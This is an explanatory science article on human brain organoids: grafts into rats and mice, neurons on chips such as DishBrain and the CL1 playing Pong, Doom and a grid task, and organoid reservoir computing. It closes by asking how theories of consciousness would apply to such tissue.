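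Rusty Gage's group at the Salk Institute in California announced the first successful transplants in 2018, according to The Atlantic's *What's Wrong With Growing Blobs of Brain Tissue?* (2018). The group placed organoids in a cavity in the cortex of mice, towards the back of the brain, and mouse blood vessels grew into the tissue. A blood supply keeps the centre of an organoid from dying, according to the review *Applications of multiphoton microscopy in imaging cerebral and retinal organoids*. The largest organoids of the time had only two to three million cells, so the mice were far from having human minds.

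### A human organoid in a newborn rat

*Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2022) described a much more detailed experiment from Pașca's laboratory at Stanford. The researchers used rats born without a thymus, an organ the immune system needs to reject foreign tissue. Three to seven days after birth, they injected one organoid, grown in a dish for 30 to 60 days, through a small hole in the skull into the part of the cortex that processes touch. In rats that young, fibres from the thalamus and other parts of the cortex are still growing into this area, so human neurons have a chance to connect with them.

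Scans about two months later showed the transplanted tissue, or graft, in 81% of the rats. Of these grafts, 87% were in the cortex. Repeated scans of the same animals showed that the grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months.

The researchers then compared the transplanted neurons with neurons from organoids of the same batch that had stayed in a dish. At seven to eight months, the transplanted neurons had cell bodies 1.5 times as wide, and their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, were six times as long in total. They also had more spines, fired faster when stimulated and received more signals from other cells. The shape measurements came from only eight neurons grown in a dish and six from grafts, but electrical recordings from about 40 cells were consistent with them. Neurons from the cortex of people after birth had electrical properties much like those of the transplanted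 neurons, but were longer and had more branches.

The grafts still had no obvious layers, and they lacked inhibitory neurons, which the organoids in the dish did have. Transplantation therefore changed the mixture and maturity of the cells as well as their connections. This makes it difficult to vary architecture alone, as with fused organoids, and the problem is probably worse here.

Cells grown in a dish can also fail to show traits that they develop in a host brain. Neurons grown from people with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disorder, branched abnormally in the rats but not in a dish at a similar age. An experimenter who studied these neurons only in a dish could wrongly conclude that they branch normally, and there is no obvious reason why the problem should be limited to the shape of neurons.

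### Whiskers and water

To find out whether the grafts received sensory signals, the team moved the rats' whiskers and recorded from the human tissue. They had given some organoids a gene for a channel that makes neurons fire in blue light, so a cell that fired within ten milliseconds of a blue flash was almost certainly human. About 54% of the human neurons identified this way fired more after a whisker moved.

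The graft's responses peaked after about 650 milliseconds, whereas a rat's touch cortex typically starts responding within about ten. Much of the signal may therefore have passed through other parts of the rat's brain before reaching the graft. The rats were also under anaesthesia during this recording and presumably felt nothing. The responses are good evidence that the graft was connected to the rat's brain, but such a connection can carry signals without any experience being involved.

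The best-known experiment tested whether the human neurons could influence behaviour. Nine rats had grafts with the light-sensitive channel, and nine controls had grafts that carried only a fluorescent marker. The researchers ran an optical fibre into each graft and trained the rats as follows:

1. A blue or a red laser came on for five seconds at a time, in mixed order.
2. A rat that licked during the blue light received water. Licking during the red light earned nothing.
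3. On the first day, the rats licked about equally during both colours.
4. By day 15, 89% of the rats with light-sensitive grafts licked more during the blue light. None of the controls had learned to do so.

Because the control rats received the same light, the other rats must have detected the activity of the human neurons, or its effects on their own neurons, rather than just the light's blue glow or warmth. When the researchers stimulated the grafts of trained rats and examined their brains 90 minutes later, they found a marker of recent activity in several regions involved in motivation, including the medial prefrontal cortex.

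This shows that human neurons can affect what a rat does, but not that they made the rat want water. Rats can also learn to treat electrical stimulation of their own cortex as a cue, much as they learn to respond to a tone. The graft may have supplied a similar cue, and the rat probably learned what it meant with its own circuits. *Author Correction* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2026) replaced a duplicated picture of human fibres in the rat brain, an error that does not affect the behavioural data.

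### Seizures, memory and anxiety

About 74% of the rats survived for a year after the operation. EEGs, which would reveal seizures, showed nothing abnormal, and the team found no deficits in movement or memory. *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, a systematic review, reports that rats with grafts also behaved like controls in an open arena, where anxious rodents tend to stay near the walls, and in fear conditioning, which tests whether an animal learns to freeze at a signal of danger.

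The same review describes a different result from a group led by Dong. They put organoids in the medial prefrontal cortex of mice, and eight weeks later these mice froze more than controls in a fear-conditioning test. The review suggests that the results differ because the grafts were in different places. That is plausible, since a graft's influence must depend on which host circuits it joins, but the two groups also used different species. Tests like these can miss subtle changes, so the rats' normal results don't show that the grafts had no effect on them.

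### Other hosts and other sites

Later work has shown that the host can be an adult. *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice reveal functional connection* reports that visual stimuli produced electrical responses in organoids in the cortex of adult mice, and that these matched the responses of the surrounding mouse cortex. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* reviews another experiment, in which many transplanted neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice responded selectively to flashing lights or striped patterns. Researchers have also recorded visual responses from organoids in the injured visual system of adult rats, according to *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology*.

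Other groups have used transplants to repair damage. *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* describes work by Zheng and colleagues, who put midbrain organoids into mice with movement problems caused by a toxin. The mice partly recovered. Recovery is good evidence that a graft is useful, but an animal can walk better without any change in what it experiences.

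### Mice with a human cortex

In all these experiments the host kept most of its own brain. Pașca told Live Science that human neurons develop about 20 times more slowly than a rodent's, so the host's cells take most of the available connections first (*Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'*). In September 2026, his group published a way around this in Nature. They engineered mice to grow almost no cortex, then transplanted human cortical organoids into the newborns (The Transmitter, *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex*, 2026).

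*Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026) describes in detail the transplant study by Kaganovsky and colleagues. Nita Farahany is a legal scholar at Duke University, and one of the two writers sat on the study's unpaid advisory board. The mice lacked about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus, a region essential for memory. Three months after the transplant, human tissue made up 91.9% of the cortical volume in the seven animals measured. The researchers call mice with the graft xenocortical and mice without it apallial. Human fibres grew as far as the spinal cord in the neck, according to *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue* in International Business Times.

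Pașca told WYSO, in *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), that the apallial mice moved well despite lacking half their brain volume, but did poorly on memory tasks. The table, based on Farahany and Seth's account, compares the xenocortical mice with normal and apallial ones.

| What the researchers measured in xenocortical mice | Compared with normal mice | Compared with apallial mice |
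|---|---|---|
| Remembering which arms of a Y-shaped maze they had explored | Both groups beat chance | Apallial mice did not beat chance |
| Linking two stimuli separated by a gap in time | Worse | Same deficit |
| Time at the centre of a dark chamber | Less | Less |
| Standing on their hind legs | Less | Not less |
| Walking after a period of too little oxygen | Impaired, unlike normal mice | Impaired, unlike apallial mice |

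The comparison with apallial mice is more informative because the two groups differ mainly in the graft. The human tissue seems to have restored some memory for places. It also seems to have made the mice avoid the centre of the chamber. Researchers often interpret this as a sign of anxiety, which would matter for the animals' welfare.

Farahany and Seth think that a xenocortical mouse may have no conscious experience. Waves of activity crossed the whole graft in about 100 milliseconds, but they resembled activity in a fetus's cortex in mid-pregnancy much more than the varied activity of an awake adult brain. The experiment ended when the human cells were about six months old. One estimate puts the earliest plausible start of human consciousness at about six months of pregnancy, though Farahany and Seth warn that the graft's development is hard to compare with a fetus's.

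Farahany and Seth also point to cells in the grafts that resembled von Economo neurons, large cells that rodents lack and that scientists have linked to social and emotional processing in humans and some other large-brained animals. They think this raises the possibility that more mature mice could have emotional states with human-like properties. A few cells with a similar shape are weak evidence for that, and Farahany and Seth found no sign of human-like abilities in the mice tested so far.

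### Graft, host or hybrid

Suppose an animal with a human graft passed a test that researchers accepted as a sign of consciousness. The experience might belong to the host alone, with the graft only supplying signals, much as a cochlear implant supplies signals to a deaf person's auditory nerve but is not thought to hear anything itself. It might instead belong to a hybrid, a single animal whose mind depends partly on human tissue, as a person's sight depends on their visual cortex. Or the graft might have an experience of its own, separate from the animal's.

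The host's own experience, plus an extra signal from the graft, can explain everything the Stanford rats did. The case for a hybrid is stronger in the xenocortical mice, because they remembered the maze and the apallial mice did not. But memory can work without experience, and the graft may have helped without processing anything. Neurons in the thalamus tend to die when they lose their targets in the cortex, so the human tissue might only have kept more of the mouse's own cells alive.

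Behaviour could not reveal an experience confined to the graft, because the graft can act only through the host. In 2019, Seth, Tim Bayne and Marcello Massimini raised the related possibility that isolated brain tissue might form "islands of awareness". The activity recorded so far gives little support for rich experience. In Revah's rats, bursts of about half a second alternated with silences of about two seconds, and each burst involved roughly 73% of the recorded cells. Under anaesthesia, such bursts can also line up with the host's slow waves, so the graft's rhythm may partly come from the host.

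Most current theories tie consciousness in mammals to the cortex. If they are right, an apallial mouse, which lacks a cortex, may have no experience, and any experience in a xenocortical mouse would probably depend on the human tissue. Other theorists think the brainstem and nearby structures are enough for basic experience. On their view, the apallial mouse is already conscious, and the graft has at most changed what its experience is like. Both groups could therefore agree on how the mice behaved but disagree on what the transplant added.

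### Ways to separate them

One option is to silence the graft. Revah's group used light to make human neurons fire, and other light-sensitive proteins can stop neurons from firing. Researchers could switch off a xenocortical mouse's graft for a few minutes in the maze, then switch it back on. If the mouse lost its way only while the graft was off, the graft would be contributing to memory beyond keeping mouse cells alive.

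The oxygen experiment was an accidental and much cruder version of this. Low oxygen damaged the human tissue, and the mice then walked abnormally, while apallial mice given the same treatment did not. Either the mice's movements had come to rely on the graft, or the damaged graft was sending disruptive signals. Silencing has the same ambiguity, because switching off one region disturbs others that receive its signals. If the graft had an experience of its own, silencing the graft would end that experience without any outward sign.

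Researchers could address the host's influence more directly by blocking the release of signals from the human fibres while leaving the incoming fibres and blood supply intact. The human neurons could still respond to whisker stimulation but no longer affect the rat, so any remaining behaviour would come from the host. Recordings would show what the graft did by itself, though its input would still come through the rat's brain. Cutting the incoming fibres as well would remove the sensory input that made the transplant useful.

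In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect most of one hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave its blood supply intact. The child can still describe their experiences using the connected hemisphere, but the disconnected one can't report whether it has any. A human organoid graft that was kept alive by an animal's blood supply but had no neural connections to its brain would present the same problem, in tissue that had never been part of a person.

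A rodent graft would instead test whether it matters that the cells are human. *Temporal uncoupling of radial glia lineage progression in cortical organoids* describes mouse organoids that reproduce major aspects of cortical development, so researchers could try transplanting them into apallial mice. If these mice remembered the maze as well as mice with human grafts, the benefit would come from having cortical tissue, whatever its species. If they did better or worse, the cause might be maturity rather than species, because a mouse graft would mature in weeks while a human graft of the same age would still be at a fetal stage. Matching the grafts by maturity would mean testing hosts of very different ages.

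The comparison would be more informative if human grafts gave mice an ability that mouse grafts did not. Farahany and Seth suggest testing sensitivity to geometric regularities such as right angles and symmetry. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues argue that this sensitivity is unusually strong in humans. Farahany and Seth concede that the test may be impractical because it needs a suitably organised visual cortex. A positive result would be strong evidence that human tissue had changed how the animal processes what it sees. But a computer program can also detect right angles, so someone who doubted that the mouse was conscious would have no reason to change their mind.

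## Neurons on chips: DishBrain and its successors

A neuron-on-chip system has no host animal, so a rat's own brain can't contribute to its performance. But it relies on a computer, and in some recent systems the computer's software learns. If the software did most of the learning, researchers can infer little about the neurons from a good score. They can at least read the software and switch parts of it off, which they can't do with a rat.

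### How DishBrain worked

Brett Kagan of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and his colleagues took cortical cells from mouse embryos and grew others from human stem cells (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*). They spread roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells over each chip in a single layer, and the cells formed connections that the researchers had not designed. The mouse cells were ready for testing after about 10 days and most of the human cells after about 80.

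The chip had 26,000 platinum electrodes in an area about three millimetres across. It could record from 1,024 of them at once, but the team could control only eight separately for stimulation. Everything the cells received about the game came through those eight points. The game was a version of Pong with one paddle and a wall to play against, and it worked as follows:

1. The computer sent pulses to one of the eight electrodes, depending on where the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulses came four times a second when the ball was at the far wall and sped up to 40 times a second as it approached.
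2. Every 10 milliseconds, the computer counted spikes in two other parts of the chip, the motor regions. More firing in one moved the paddle up, and more firing in the other moved it down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst together, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second.
4. When the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. After a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

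The decoding software did not learn during the main experiments. It only adjusted the spike counts so that a culture with one naturally busier side didn't constantly push the paddle in one direction. In an earlier pilot study, an algorithm had tried several layouts for the motor regions, and the team then gave every culture the layout chosen most often.

The system could still produce misleading results, because an electrode can record a stimulation pulse as a spike. The ball's position could then affect the paddle's movement directly, bypassing the neurons. The team's early method of filtering out these false spikes did not work, so the final version ignored the motor regions whenever the computer sent a pulse.

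### Surprise as a teaching signal

A thirsty rat will learn to lick for water, but a layer of cells has no thirst, so the team needed another way to make hits different from misses. They took it from the free energy principle, a theory developed by Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors.

According to the free energy principle, anything that maintains itself as separate from its surroundings acts to reduce surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of an input's probability, given what the system expects. If a pulse is equally likely to arrive at any of eight electrodes, its location carries a surprise of three bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. If the location is certain, the surprise is zero. A system usually can't calculate its surprise directly, so the theory uses variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise and which the system can reduce.

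A system can reduce surprise by changing its expectations or by changing its input. A driver who hears an unexpected rattle, for example, can get used to it or tighten the loose screw. In DishBrain, a miss brings noise that the cells cannot learn to predict, while a hit brings the same burst of stimulation every time. If the free energy principle is right, the cells should come to fire in ways that produce hits.

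This reasoning doesn't require the cells to feel anything. Kagan and colleagues describe neural cultures as holding "beliefs", but in this theory a belief is a mathematical description of a system's internal state. The theory also leaves open whether random stimulation could be unpleasant for a culture that did have experiences.

### What improved, and by how much

The main experiment covered 399 sessions, each 20 minutes long. Besides the neurons, the researchers tested chips that held only nutrient fluid, a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle, and resting cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any signals. They scored each session by average rally length, measured in hits per miss, and compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen.

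Only the cultures that received the game's signals improved. Human kidney cells, which don't fire, showed no learning either. In the later period, both mouse and human neurons had longer rallies on average than every control group.

The published *t* values, which compare an average change with its uncertainty, were 6.15 for the 101 mouse sessions and 10.44 for the 138 human ones. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cultures and 0.9 for human ones. These are respectable effects, but they measure how consistently the cultures improved, not how well they played. Human cultures started out worse than the chips with no cells, so some of their gain was catching up. Even in the later period, they did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits than those chips.

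The evidence is also weaker than the tiny *p*-values make it look. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and the 101 mouse sessions from nine. A *p*-value of around 10⁻¹⁹ can't come from 11 cultures, so the analysis must have counted each session as an independent observation, even though sessions from the same culture share its quirks. Still, a pure fluke is unlikely, because neurons from two species improved and the controls didn't.

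Press reports often repeated the paper's phrase about learning "within five minutes", but the comparison between the two periods can't time the improvement that precisely. The neurons' firing gives the figure some support, because activity in the two motor regions became less correlated for about five minutes and then levelled off. That trend was weak, explaining about 1% of the variation. The improvement didn't seem to carry over between sessions, and the researchers found no robust learning from one day to the next.

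Human cultures ended slightly ahead of mouse cultures, which Kagan and colleagues describe as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. But the human cells were about 70 days older and had been prepared in a completely different way. The same problem makes it hard to compare human and mouse grafts.

A further 486 sessions compared three feedback conditions. Some cultures played the standard game. Others received silence instead of noise after a miss, and no burst after a hit. The last group received no feedback, and the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle when they missed. Only the standard cultures improved significantly over time, although those that received silence did better than those with no feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for the cultures to improve without some consequence for missing it.

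It is harder to say whether predictability was the important part of that consequence, because the burst after a hit and the noise after a miss differed in voltage, speed and duration as well as in order. Kagan and colleagues mention a more ordinary explanation, that fast pulses strengthen whichever connections are active at the time of a hit, while random pulses disturb connections after a miss. An experiment that changed only the order of the pulses, keeping their number and strength the same, would test the theory more directly.

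Other results fit the theory only partly. The researchers used the information entropy of the neurons' firing, a measure of its disorder, as a stand-in for average surprise. As they had predicted, entropy fell during play and rose after the random noise, but it rose even more after the silence, from which the cultures learned less. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive, which seems about right.

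### The argument about "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In the paper, this means being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition from Friston's earlier work. By that definition, the claim follows almost directly from the learning result, since the cells received signals and changed how they responded. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and adjusts its route would also meet this definition.

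Most readers take sentience to involve feeling. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (*Neuron*, 2023), Balci and colleagues, a large group of neuroscientists, argued that the experiments did not justify words such as "sentience" and "intelligence", and that using them could mislead the public.

Kagan and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They defended their use of "sentience" because they had defined it, and pointed out that researchers have no agreed vocabulary for systems like theirs. In 2024, Kagan, Levin and others called on researchers to develop a common terminology for all kinds of intelligent systems.

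Most people see only the paper's title, which uses the word "sentience" without the definition given in the text. A reader who keeps to that definition won't be misled about what the team found. The controls tested whether the feedback caused the changes in firing, and none tested for feeling.

Later work from Cortical Labs has been more careful. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a 2026 preprint written with Honda Research Institute Europe, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues define learning as adaptation that improves measurable performance on a task. They avoid the word "memory" because they have not yet formally defined it.

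### The CL1

Cortical Labs has since turned the idea behind DishBrain, a laboratory set-up, into a product called the CL1. The company launched it in Barcelona on 2 March 2025, according to a New Atlas article reposted on SoylentNews. Human neurons sit on a flat array inside a box that supplies nutrients and gas and controls their temperature. Customers can also use the neurons remotely through a service called the Cortical Cloud, sending patterns of pulses and receiving a list of spikes with their times and locations.

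Sources disagree about the CL1's basic specifications. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) gives about 800,000 neurons and 64 electrodes, 60 of which users can control, while the launch article gives 59 electrodes. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives about eight million neurons. The lower neuron count is more plausible. CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* (2026), from a Russian technology site, mentions systems with 16 million neurons, which is the total for 20 units of 800,000 neurons each, and a cluster of 20 CL1s announced in Singapore in August 2026.

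The CL1 records from far fewer places than DishBrain did, so it gives a less detailed picture of the cells' activity, but it can stimulate them at many more places. CNews reports that computing time costs about $2,200 a month. The market has few rules of its own.

Closed loops existed before DishBrain. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* credits the earlier system NeuroRighter as the first commercial platform for them. Cortical Labs widened access, so a programmer who has never grown a cell can now run an experiment on living neurons.

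### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player walks through corridors and shoots monsters. The company used roughly 200,000 cells, about a quarter of the number used for Pong, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character fired its weapons and explored, but the neurons played clumsily and the character died often.

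Kagan said the demonstration showed "adaptive, real-time goal directed learning", as quoted in Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*. The code gives reason for caution. R&D World describes how the programmer, Cole, built it:

- A neural network for processing images and a standard reinforcement-learning program help to turn the screen into pulses.
- The neurons respond with spikes.
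- A second piece of trainable software turns the spike counts into moves.
- Rewards for good play go to the software as well as shaping what the neurons receive.

Learning software is therefore on both sides of the neurons. Cole has had to work to stop the decoder from beating the game on its own. A decoder trained on rewards can learn to use any signal that varies with the screen, even if the cells producing it have not changed. If the cells carry no useful signal, the decoder may learn a fixed habit, such as shooting constantly.

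Cole included settings that replace the decoder's output with random numbers or zeros, and the game still runs. An experiment to show that the neurons contribute would need to compare scores under these settings with scores from real spikes. To show that the neurons learn, it would also need to train the software, freeze it, and see whether play keeps improving.

### Twelve settings out of 1,296

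Zhou and colleagues used much simpler software. They placed a simulated agent and a piece of food on a grid of 36 squares. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. The rate of pulses sent to the neurons indicated whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. The computer counted spikes in three regions of the chip, one for each action, and chose the action whose region was most active relative to its normal level. The neurons received regular bursts of pulses after useful moves and random ones after all others, much as in DishBrain.

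The hard part was finding pulses that the cells could learn from. The team varied six settings, including the fastest pulse rate, the strength of each pulse and how long the neurons had to respond, which gave 1,296 configurations. They screened these on 16 cultures, then kept 64 of the configurations and tested them on ten other cultures. The cultures played for about 4,000 hours in total. Twelve configurations produced consistent improvement.

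The neurons did better when they played five rounds of 30 moves, with two-minute rests between rounds, than when they played 150 moves without a break. In the test with rests, improvement appeared from the third round. The best configurations earned 5.6 times as much reward as a replay of the neurons' spontaneous activity, compared with 3.6 times as much in the test without a break.

The encoder, decoder and feedback rules stayed fixed during each trial, so the software could not improve. The researchers also ran the task on chips with fluid but no cells, and with the three decoding regions scrambled. The agent's choices did not come to match the smell signal in either case. This is better evidence than the Doom video that the cells learned.

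The comparison with conventional AI needs more care. The cultures scored 18% and 25% higher than a deep Q-network, a type of program that learns by trial and error, when both had 150 moves, but such programs usually need far more practice. The task is also so easy that a program with three rules would do very well: go forward if the smell is ahead, turn left if it is to the left, and otherwise turn right. Zhou and colleagues left out rule-based programs because they wanted to compare systems that learn.

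Picking the best 12 settings from over a thousand candidates also risks including some that did well by luck. The team reduced this risk by testing the selected settings on different cultures, where learning appeared again. They acknowledge that stimulation from one trial may have affected the next, because the rest between trials was the same length as the rest between rounds. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *Robot dog with a chip based on living neurons created in Australia*.

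Over 99% of the configurations did not produce reliable learning, even though the cells could evidently learn. If a culture fails a test for signs of consciousness, the cause may therefore be the pulses rather than the neurons.

### The robot dog

Cortical Labs has also used neurons on a chip to steer a four-legged robot to a target on a simple map. A program analysed the cells' responses and turned them into movement commands, according to Techno-Science's *A robot dog guided by living human neurons*. CNews quotes Kagan as saying that robots already control their bodies well but struggle with higher-level decisions. Presumably the neurons influenced where the robot went, while ordinary software moved its legs.

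IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy* presents the robot as part of the same research as the grid study. But the main experiments in Zhou and colleagues' preprint all took place in simulation, and its abstract mentions robots only as a possible future application. None of these news reports describes a run with the neurons removed or their signals scrambled, so the robot demonstration adds little to the evidence for learning. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* cites an earlier system of this kind, in which mouse cortical neurons controlled a robotic hand with touch sensors.

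### Organoids as reservoirs

Some groups use organoids for computing without having them play a game, through a method called reservoir computing. A researcher sends a signal into a complicated system, records how it responds, and trains a simple program to read the answer from the response. The system itself needs no training. In principle, a bucket of water will do, provided that different signals make different ripples and the ripples from earlier signals last long enough to mix with later ones. Organoids suit this role because their neurons connect in many loops, so the effects of a pulse last after it ends.

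The best-known example is Indiana University's Brainoware, published in Nature Electronics in December 2023. Cincinnati Children's' *Brain Organoids Power New Wave of Computer Science Innovation* (2023) reports that the system learned to tell human speakers apart. The researchers turned features of the sound into pulses of different strengths at different electrodes, and trained software to identify the speaker from the tissue's response. The Bristol Braille study reports that the organoids got steadily better at such tasks, which would suggest that the tissue changed. The evidence would be stronger if the readout software stayed fixed while accuracy rose.

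The Braille study, published in October 2026, used organoids belonging to FinalSpark, a company that rents them out over the internet. Each was about half a millimetre wide, with about 10,000 neurons and eight electrodes. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over the 26 letters at five depths, ten times each, for 1,300 recordings. The researchers divided the sensor into eight areas, one for each electrode. They converted the strength, length, timing and variability of the touch in each area into the number, width, delay and strength of that electrode's pulses.

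They then counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second and trained a standard classifier to name the letter. It was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with 3.85% for guessing. The organoids received no feedback or training.

IBTimes UK reports that a classifier reading the pulse patterns directly, without any organoid, was right 82% of the time. So with clean data, one organoid lost much of the information, and three together recovered about as much as the classifier got from the patterns directly. The classifier did the recognising, and the organoids passed the signal on in an altered form.

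In the study, three organoids also coped with noise better than direct decoding did. In the preprint version, the noise always affected four of the recorded channels, which was half of the eight channels from one organoid but only a sixth of the 24 from three, so it isn't surprising that three held up better than one. The three organoids were not connected to each other. They received the same pulses separately, and the computer combined their outputs. Unlike the work with connected organoids in Tokyo, the result therefore gives no evidence about how the layout of a living network affects what it does.

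### What experimenters can set, and what they can't

The table shows how neurons and software divide the work in each system.

| System | What the neurons do | What the software does | Does the software learn? | Evidence that the neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain | Turn pulses into firing that moves the paddle | Runs the game and compares two spike counts | No, in the main experiments | Longer rallies within a session, but not from day to day |
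| Grid navigation | Turn pulses into firing that selects a move | Runs the grid and compares three spike counts | Not during a trial; a search chose the settings beforehand | Better scores over five rounds, and none of this trend without cells |
| Doom | Turn pulses into spikes | Converts the screen into pulses and the spikes into moves | Yes, on both sides of the neurons | Not yet separated from the software's own learning |
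| Robot dog | Influence where the robot goes | Converts spikes into commands | Not reported | None reported |
| Brainoware | Transform sound signals | Identifies the speaker | Yes | Improvement over time |
| Braille | Transform touch signals | Identifies the letter | Yes | None |

In all these systems, the experimenter chooses where signals enter and leave the tissue, what they stand for and what follows from each response. In DishBrain's feedback experiment, this control let the team remove the consequences of a miss without changing the cells or the ball signal. Changing an animal's relationship to its surroundings that cleanly is very difficult. Kagan and colleagues suggest delaying the feedback to see how much its timing matters. Experimenters can also choose the cells. Zhou and colleagues mixed cortical neurons with neurons of the type found in the hippocampus in some cultures, and added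 support cells to some.

However, these choices mostly concern the connections between the tissue and the computer. The neurons still form their own connections with each other, and loops inside the tissue remain when the experimenter opens the external loop. Comparing an open with a closed loop therefore tests the effect of acting on an environment, but it does not control the tissue's internal wiring.

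Some researchers have started to control that wiring as well. The Bristol preprint cites work in which neurons, guided into a pathway with two inputs and one output, acted as a logic gate. One of the gates produced this way was NAND, which gives a signal unless both inputs are on. Engineers can build any digital circuit from enough NAND gates. In principle, then, someone could give living neurons a computer's architecture, though current methods are a long way from producing a circuit of any useful size.

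## What the main theories predict for these systems

Theories of consciousness come mostly from experiments on people who can say what they experience, and none of them explains how to test for consciousness in cells in a dish. To get a prediction, researchers have to identify the structure or process that a theory treats as essential and then look for it in the tissue. Neurologists already do something similar with patients who have severe brain injuries. Some of these patients are aware but can't move or speak, so doctors look for brain activity that a theory links to consciousness.

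Owen, Huang and colleagues, including Lavazza, took the same approach to organoids in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (2023). They examined GNWT, IIT and the temporal circuit hypothesis, a newer theory that two of them had helped to develop. They point out that a patient usually spoke and acted before the injury, so a doctor knows the patient was once conscious. An organoid has no such history, so its anatomy and activity are the only evidence.

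### Broadcast across a workspace

According to GNWT, consciousness requires specialised systems and a workspace that broadcasts information to all of them. In people, neurons with long fibres linking the frontal and parietal lobes do much of the broadcasting. Current organoids have no equivalent long-range connections between cortical areas, according to *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*. Owen and colleagues add that these connections run for centimetres in a human brain, while an organoid is a few millimetres wide.

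Distance alone can't be what matters, because a mouse's whole brain is only a centimetre or two long. The more serious problem is that a lone cortical organoid has nothing to broadcast to, because its cells aren't grouped into specialised areas.

An assembloid could in principle supply the missing parts, with one organoid acting as the workspace and several others connected to it as specialised systems. Owen and colleagues ask how many specialised systems this would take, and whether one or two would be enough. They also cite arguments that a handful of units could implement a workspace. If so, a network like the Tokyo group's 18 connected organoids might already be large enough, although organoids all grown with the same protocol aren't specialised.

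It is also hard to say which parts of an organoid would count as specialised. Neurologists know that Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, is involved in speech because damage to it disrupts speech. An organoid doesn't speak, see or hear, so researchers can't identify its parts by what they do. They can only look for parts that anatomically resemble brain regions with known functions. Stanford's sensory-pathway assembloid partly avoids this problem, since one of its parts detects capsaicin, but its cortical part doesn't broadcast back to the others.

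DishBrain has no workspace either. Its motor regions had separate jobs only because the software treated them differently. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst together, but the computer, rather than the neurons, broadcast that signal.

A grafted organoid has better prospects under GNWT, because it can join its host's workspace. Owen and colleagues raise a question about boundaries here, asking whether a broadcast is still global if it reaches every specialised system in a mouse's own brain but misses the graft. Presumably the mouse doesn't lose consciousness because the graft missed a signal, so the sensible reading is that the graft stays outside the workspace and contributes to the mouse's experience only if its neurons start to take part in the broadcast.

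### A self and a world

According to the temporal circuit hypothesis, consciousness depends on the brain's ability to switch between attending inwards, as in daydreaming, and attending outwards, as when a glass slips from your hand. The default mode network is most active when attention turns inwards, and the dorsal attention network when it turns outwards. The anterior insula, a region folded inside the cortex, controls the switching. In conscious people, brain activity passes through intermediate states between the two networks. Under anaesthesia or after a severe brain injury, activity reaches both networks less often.

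A lone organoid has no senses, so it has nothing that could serve as the outward-facing network. Some organoids grow simple light-sensitive structures, which could give an assembloid a very crude view of its surroundings. The inward side is harder to supply because, on this hypothesis, experience needs a self that is aware of its environment. Owen and colleagues concede that researchers can't assume an organoid has a self, as they can with a volunteer. Trees and heart organoids are alive but have no self. Researchers would therefore have to establish that the tissue contains a subject before applying the hypothesis, which is close to the question they wanted it to answer.

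A closed loop gives neurons on a chip a simple environment to respond to, but it doesn't give them an inward-facing network. The hypothesis therefore rules out consciousness in every preparation except the transplant, where human neurons might join the host's existing networks.

### Feedback within a patch of cortex

Recurrent processing theory is easier to satisfy because it requires only local feedback, and neurons in organoids and on chips connect to each other in loops.

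Whether such loops are enough for consciousness depends on how one reads Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which he developed to explain vision. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) summarises his view as the claim that feedback binds representations of separate features, such as colour and shape, into a representation of one object. On this strict reading, a lone organoid does not meet the theory's requirement, because it receives no signals about colours or shapes for feedback to bind. Almost every culture would meet a looser requirement that counted any feedback between neurons.

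Assembloids could help decide between the readings. In the sensory-pathway assembloid, signals travel up from sensory neurons to cortical tissue, which resembles the initial sweep that Lamme considers unconscious. The theory's supporters would also want signals to travel back down. A 2019 study by Xiang and colleagues, which Croxford and Bayne cite, reported that thalamic and cortical organoids grew connections in both directions after fusion. An assembloid with both sensory input and two-way connections would be a much better candidate for consciousness under the theory than either of these, and researchers could compare it with one that lacked the downward connections.

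DishBrain's neurons also formed loops, but in a single layer with no higher and lower levels of processing. In the Stanford rats, the human neurons received touch signals and sent fibres into the rats' brains, so a graft could plausibly take part in the kind of feedback Lamme describes.

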